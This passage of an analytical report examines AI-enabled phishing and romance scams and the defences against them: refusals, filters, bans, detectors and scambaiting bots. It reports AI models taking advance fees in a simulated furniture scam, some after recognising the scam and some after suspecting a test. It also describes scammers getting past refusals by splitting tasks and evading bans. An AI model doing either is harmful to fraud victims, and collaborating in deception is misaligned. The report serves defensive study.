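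Rozema and Davis did have an untrained group in their trial at an American financial technology company, where training was mandatory and came before the test. Among 12,511 employees, neither lectures nor interactive exercises made a significant difference. But the untrained group had only 462 people. If about a tenth of them clicked, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the hospital's. The trial is better evidence against the large reductions that Grimes describes.

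The wording of a lesson may affect whether people click again. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analyzed 17 campaigns of test emails sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one test email had a 20 percent chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9 percent for those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. Even after adjusting for these, clicking and seeing the lesson seemed to raise the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that explained how scammers use emotion, or that urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed this increase. Everyone who clicked saw some lesson, so the study can't show how they would have done without one.

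Reporting an email can protect colleagues as well as the person who reports it. In Rozema and Davis's trial, someone reported the email before anyone clicked in 36 to 55 percent of the combinations of email and training group. A security team could use that report to delete the remaining copies. This works best when everyone receives the same email. If AI writes a different one for each employee, one report may not help the security team find the others, unless the emails share a sender or a link.

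## What AI developers and defensive AI can block

AI companies could act before an attacker contacts anyone, by keeping attackers from using their models to do the work. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also run filters, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and can block them. They monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across many conversations and ban customers who break the rules.

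### Why the work looks harmless

A model can refuse a harmful request only if it can recognize the harm. A fake login page has the same logo, two boxes and button as a real one. It becomes phishing when somebody puts it at a misleading address and collects the passwords, usually after the model has finished. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an Iranian user who was building malware and phishing pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it was less consistent when the user divided the work into ordinary-looking web-development tasks.

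Building a false relationship is even harder to recognize. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, point out that remembering someone's worries, drafting a follow-up message and scheduling the next contact all look like normal help. The commercial filters that Gressel and colleagues tested did not correctly flag any romance-baiting conversations. A stricter filter could also turn away victims, because they may ask about secrecy and dependence in much the same words as their manipulators.

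Tan and colleagues wrote 110 requests, half as manipulators and half as victims, and gave them to a small model running on a local computer. They then added a filter that scores each answer for relationship harm and replaces the risky ones. Compared with a general instruction to be safe, the filter raised refusals to manipulators by 34 percentage points and protective answers to victims by 39. An AI judge found no harmful answers left, but the filter used that judge's scores to decide what to block, so a near-perfect result was likely. A scammer who runs a model at home can also leave the filter out.

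### Do newer models refuse more?

In 2025, most models would help with phishing. Chatbots from five companies wrote the phishing emails for the Reuters test on older volunteers. *PhishGen* (2026) measured how often models produced phishing websites. For fake Amazon pages, GPT-4.1 complied with 96 percent of 518 requests and GPT-5, released a few months later, with 84 percent. GPT-5's pages were also much less complete imitations. Only 8 percent matched Amazon's text, compared with all of GPT-4.1's, so counting refusals alone would miss most of the difference between the two models.

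By December 2026 the strongest closed models seemed to resist carrying out romance scams. In the experiment by Francis, Bright and Gallacher, no closed model got as far as asking for a bank transfer. EconoTimes reports that the researchers didn't try to get around the models' safeguards or adapt the setup to each model, so a determined scammer might do better. The researchers also made only ten attempts per model, and a model with a one-in-four chance of completing the scam would fail all ten about 6 percent of the time.

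A test from the month before was less reassuring. For *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure had ten current models play a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. In the real version of this scam, the furniture never arrives. Each model had 120 conversations, playing both the seller and the buyer.

| Seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Took money in advance |
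|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 73% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 34% | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0% | 24% | 75% |
| Six open-weight models | 10% | 4% | 76% |

In the remaining conversations, the buyer left or the two sides reached no agreement. The four closed models took money in 40 percent of their conversations overall, about half the rate of the open-weight models.

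The two experiments probably differ because the models had different information about the fraud. An agent that invents a lover and then emails a stranger for money has information about most of the crime. Squire's instructions never used the word "scam" or said that the furniture didn't exist, and they even gave a delivery area. An honest seller could have written much the same instructions. Taking the fee is therefore weak evidence that a model would commit fraud if it had the incriminating details, but good evidence that a scammer can get help by leaving them out.

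In 472 conversations, the seller model's reasoning or messages mentioned a possible scam, and in 133 of those the model took the money anyway. Sonnet, for example, reasoned that it did "intend to deliver", although a chatbot has no means of delivering. Squire argues that models should consider what the other person stands to lose as well as whether they themselves are being honest.

Counting refusals can also mislead. Opus refused or warned in only 7 of its 120 conversations but left the buyer's money alone in 95, mostly by offering to take payment on delivery. Opus suspected a test in 38 conversations, so some of this good behavior might not carry over to real use. Each model also played both buyer and seller, so a model that was more suspicious as a buyer would look safer as a seller.

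Even Opus's refusals added almost nothing to a scammer's costs. Each payment it obtained cost about 13 cents in AI fees, compared with under half a cent for four of the open-weight models. The fee at stake in the scam was $35 or $70. A scammer who meets a refusal can try again or switch models, so refusals that stop four out of five attempts deter very few profitable scams unless the failed attempts also lead the company to close the account.

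### What a ban achieves

A company that reviews a whole account can see patterns that don't show up in any single conversation. Each of the Chinese dating studio's personas could pass for ordinary role-play, but thousands of personas with instructions to deny being automated could not. Monitoring works best against operations of this size. Someone who uses a chatbot to court 20 people is harder to detect because their account looks much like that of a customer who writes romantic fiction.

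Banned customers often come back. Anthropic describes a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. After a ban in May 2026, its operator returned within days, and later had the platform use other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. The dating studio bought its access through resellers who rotated accounts. In another case, extortionists used a key stolen from one of their victims for about three weeks, so the account that looked abusive belonged to that victim.

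As with fake social media accounts, the value of a ban depends on how much a new account costs and how much a scammer can do with it before the next ban. An AI company could make new accounts more expensive by checking customers' identities, at least for those who send millions of messages. A banned scammer can resume saved conversations with another model, but the company that banned them can warn others. Anthropic shared its findings about the studio with other AI companies, whose models the studio had used for some of its work, and gave Apple and Google details of the apps.

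### Models that nobody can withdraw

All of these measures fail if the scammer can download a model. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer gap in cybersecurity.

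A six-month gap can help when each new model brings a new danger. If a closed model can find a kind of software flaw that older models miss, defenders have six months to patch their systems before anyone can download a model with that ability. The gap doesn't give defenders that time against romance scams, which don't need the newest model. Mid-sized open-weight models were good enough in the December experiment. The model that befriended volunteers on WhatsApp for a week dates from early 2025. On either estimate of the gap, open-weight models have since passed its general capability, though benchmarks don't measure how well a model keeps up a friendship.

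Safeguards on the best models can still push people toward worse ones. Anthropic found that a researcher planning risky bird flu experiments had done all the work on its weakest models, because its filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. It judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help. Having to use a weaker model is a real handicap in biology, but it matters very little to a scammer who only wants to make small talk with a stranger.

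However, many people who use open-weight models rent them from hosting companies rather than run them themselves. Squire reached all ten models in the furniture test through online services. Those services could monitor accounts and ban scammers too, so scammers would need suitable hardware and some technical skill to run the models themselves. That might stop a newcomer with a laptop, but it would be unlikely to stop a syndicate that can afford to build compounds.

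### Detecting a scam from the victim's side

If AI developers can't stop their models from doing scammers' work, an AI on the victim's side could watch for the scam. It has an advantage over the developer of the scammer's AI because it can follow the conversation through to the request for money.

Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a detector for scams that unfold over a conversation. They argue that a request for money or secrecy is often suspicious because of its timing rather than its wording. Their system summarizes the conversation after the first three messages, then updates the summary every five messages if nothing seems wrong and every two if the threat looks high. It also tracks who the sender claims to be and checks any links, phone numbers or email addresses they send.

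The detector caught all 83 scams in a public collection of romance frauds, but that collection contains only scams, so a program that labeled everything a scam would have scored just as well. The detector also correctly classified 272 of 278 conversations (97.8 percent) in a set covering eight types of scam. That set is too small to measure the false-alarm rate that matters in practice. Even if all 278 conversations had been honest and the detector had flagged none, its true false-alarm rate could still have been about 1 percent.

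As with bank payments, even a low false-alarm rate matters, because honest chats vastly outnumber scams. If s is the share of chats that are scams, d the share of scams the detector catches and f the share of honest chats it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = s × d / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

Suppose one chat in 1,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 95 percent of scams and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest chats. In 100,000 chats, it would catch 95 of the 100 scams but also flag 999 honest chats, so only about 9 percent of its alerts would be real. For half of its alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one honest chat in 1,000.

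Checking a chat repeatedly makes this harder. A detector that runs every five messages checks a 200-message chat 40 times. If each check had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the detector would wrongly flag almost 4 percent of honest chats, and only about 2 percent of its alerts would be real. In practice the checks wouldn't be independent, so it would wrongly flag fewer chats.

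The same detector's alerts would be right more often if it waited until a new online contact brought up an investment. If one in 20 of those chats were a scam, 83 percent of the alerts would be right. But by then the victim may have had weeks to grow fond of the scammer. A sensible design might show a mild private note early on, when most alerts are wrong, and save a strong warning or a call to the bank for when money comes up.

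Detectors may also misclassify requests for money more often than one would expect. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification*, built a chatbot for the messaging app Line that uses GPT-4o to identify which of seven stages a romance scam has reached. They tested it on 152 short texts from Reddit, without the surrounding conversation. It correctly placed 74 percent of the texts about grooming but only 8 of the 28 about the first request for money. It assigned the other 20 to the next stage, in which the scammer asks for more, so a user would still have seen a warning. The test's bigger weakness is that every text came from a scam, and many were accounts written afterward by people who already suspected one, such as someone whose relative had sent a stranger thousands of dollars.

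Neither test shows whether a person who trusts a scammer would listen to the detector. The detector also raises a privacy concern, because it has to read people's chats. Adnan and colleagues chose open-weight models so that people wouldn't have to send their conversations to an AI company. But their main text model has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a phone, so most users would still have to trust someone else to run it on a server.

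### Wasting a bot's time

AI has made scambaiting easy to do on a large scale, since one program can pose as thousands of gullible pensioners at once. It works by wasting scammers' labor. A bot that occupies a worker for two hours costs the scammer $4.50 at the global average wage of $2.25 an hour. If the scammer also uses a bot, the same conversation costs each side a few cents.

Satyam and colleagues therefore suggest targeting the accounts where scammers receive money, which remain scarce. A scammer who expects a payment has to say where to send it. A baiting bot can then report the bank account or cryptocurrency address to a bank or an exchange, which can block it. In an earlier real-world deployment with more than 2,600 conversations, scammers revealed these details in about 32 percent of the conversations that had run long enough, after an average of ten turns.

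The researchers model the contest as a game in which the scammer doesn't know whether the other party is a victim or a bot, and revises the odds after each reply. The scammer may expose an account by continuing or lose a payment by quitting. If bots make up 30 percent of the scammer's contacts, the bots obtain account details in 23 percent of their conversations. The total number of exposed accounts peaks when bots make up about 45 percent of contacts. Above that, scammers get so suspicious that they abandon most bots early.

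In the model, scamming becomes unprofitable when bots make up between 55 and 60 percent of those who answer. That threshold depends on how much the scammer loses by talking to a bot, which is 32 points on average, compared with a gain of 53 from talking to a victim. If cheaper AI cut the loss to a tenth and nothing else changed, bots would have to make up about 94 percent of those who answer. Making scams unprofitable by wasting the scammer's time is therefore unrealistic against an automated scammer.

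Exposing accounts is a more durable defense. When the researchers cut the scammer's cost per conversation to one eighth, the share of bots that obtained account details rose from 22 to 32 percent. A scammer who loses little by continuing has less reason to quit a doubtful conversation. The scammer's average earnings per conversation also rose by more than a third, so the defender gained information without making the scam less attractive.

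How well the bots work depends heavily on whether scammers learn to recognize them. If scammers became perfect at reading the signs and the bots didn't improve, the bots would get account details in only 2 percent of conversations. The researchers find that defenders come out ahead when both sides improve equally, but equal steps on two invented scales don't show which improvement is harder to make in practice.

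The scammer in the model also starts with 50 accounts and never gets new ones, so the accounts run out in every simulation. Real gangs can recruit new mules, and cryptocurrency addresses cost nothing to replace. Exposing accounts should therefore do the most harm to scams that rely on bank transfers, but only if banks close accounts faster than gangs can replace them.

Defenders would also need more bots as scammers contact more people. When the researchers increased the number of contacts eightfold without adding bots, the scammer got through almost four times as many conversations before running out of accounts, and earned nearly twice as much from each. More bots need more accounts that look like real people's, so platforms' limits on fake accounts would also hinder defenders, unless the platforms ran the bots themselves.
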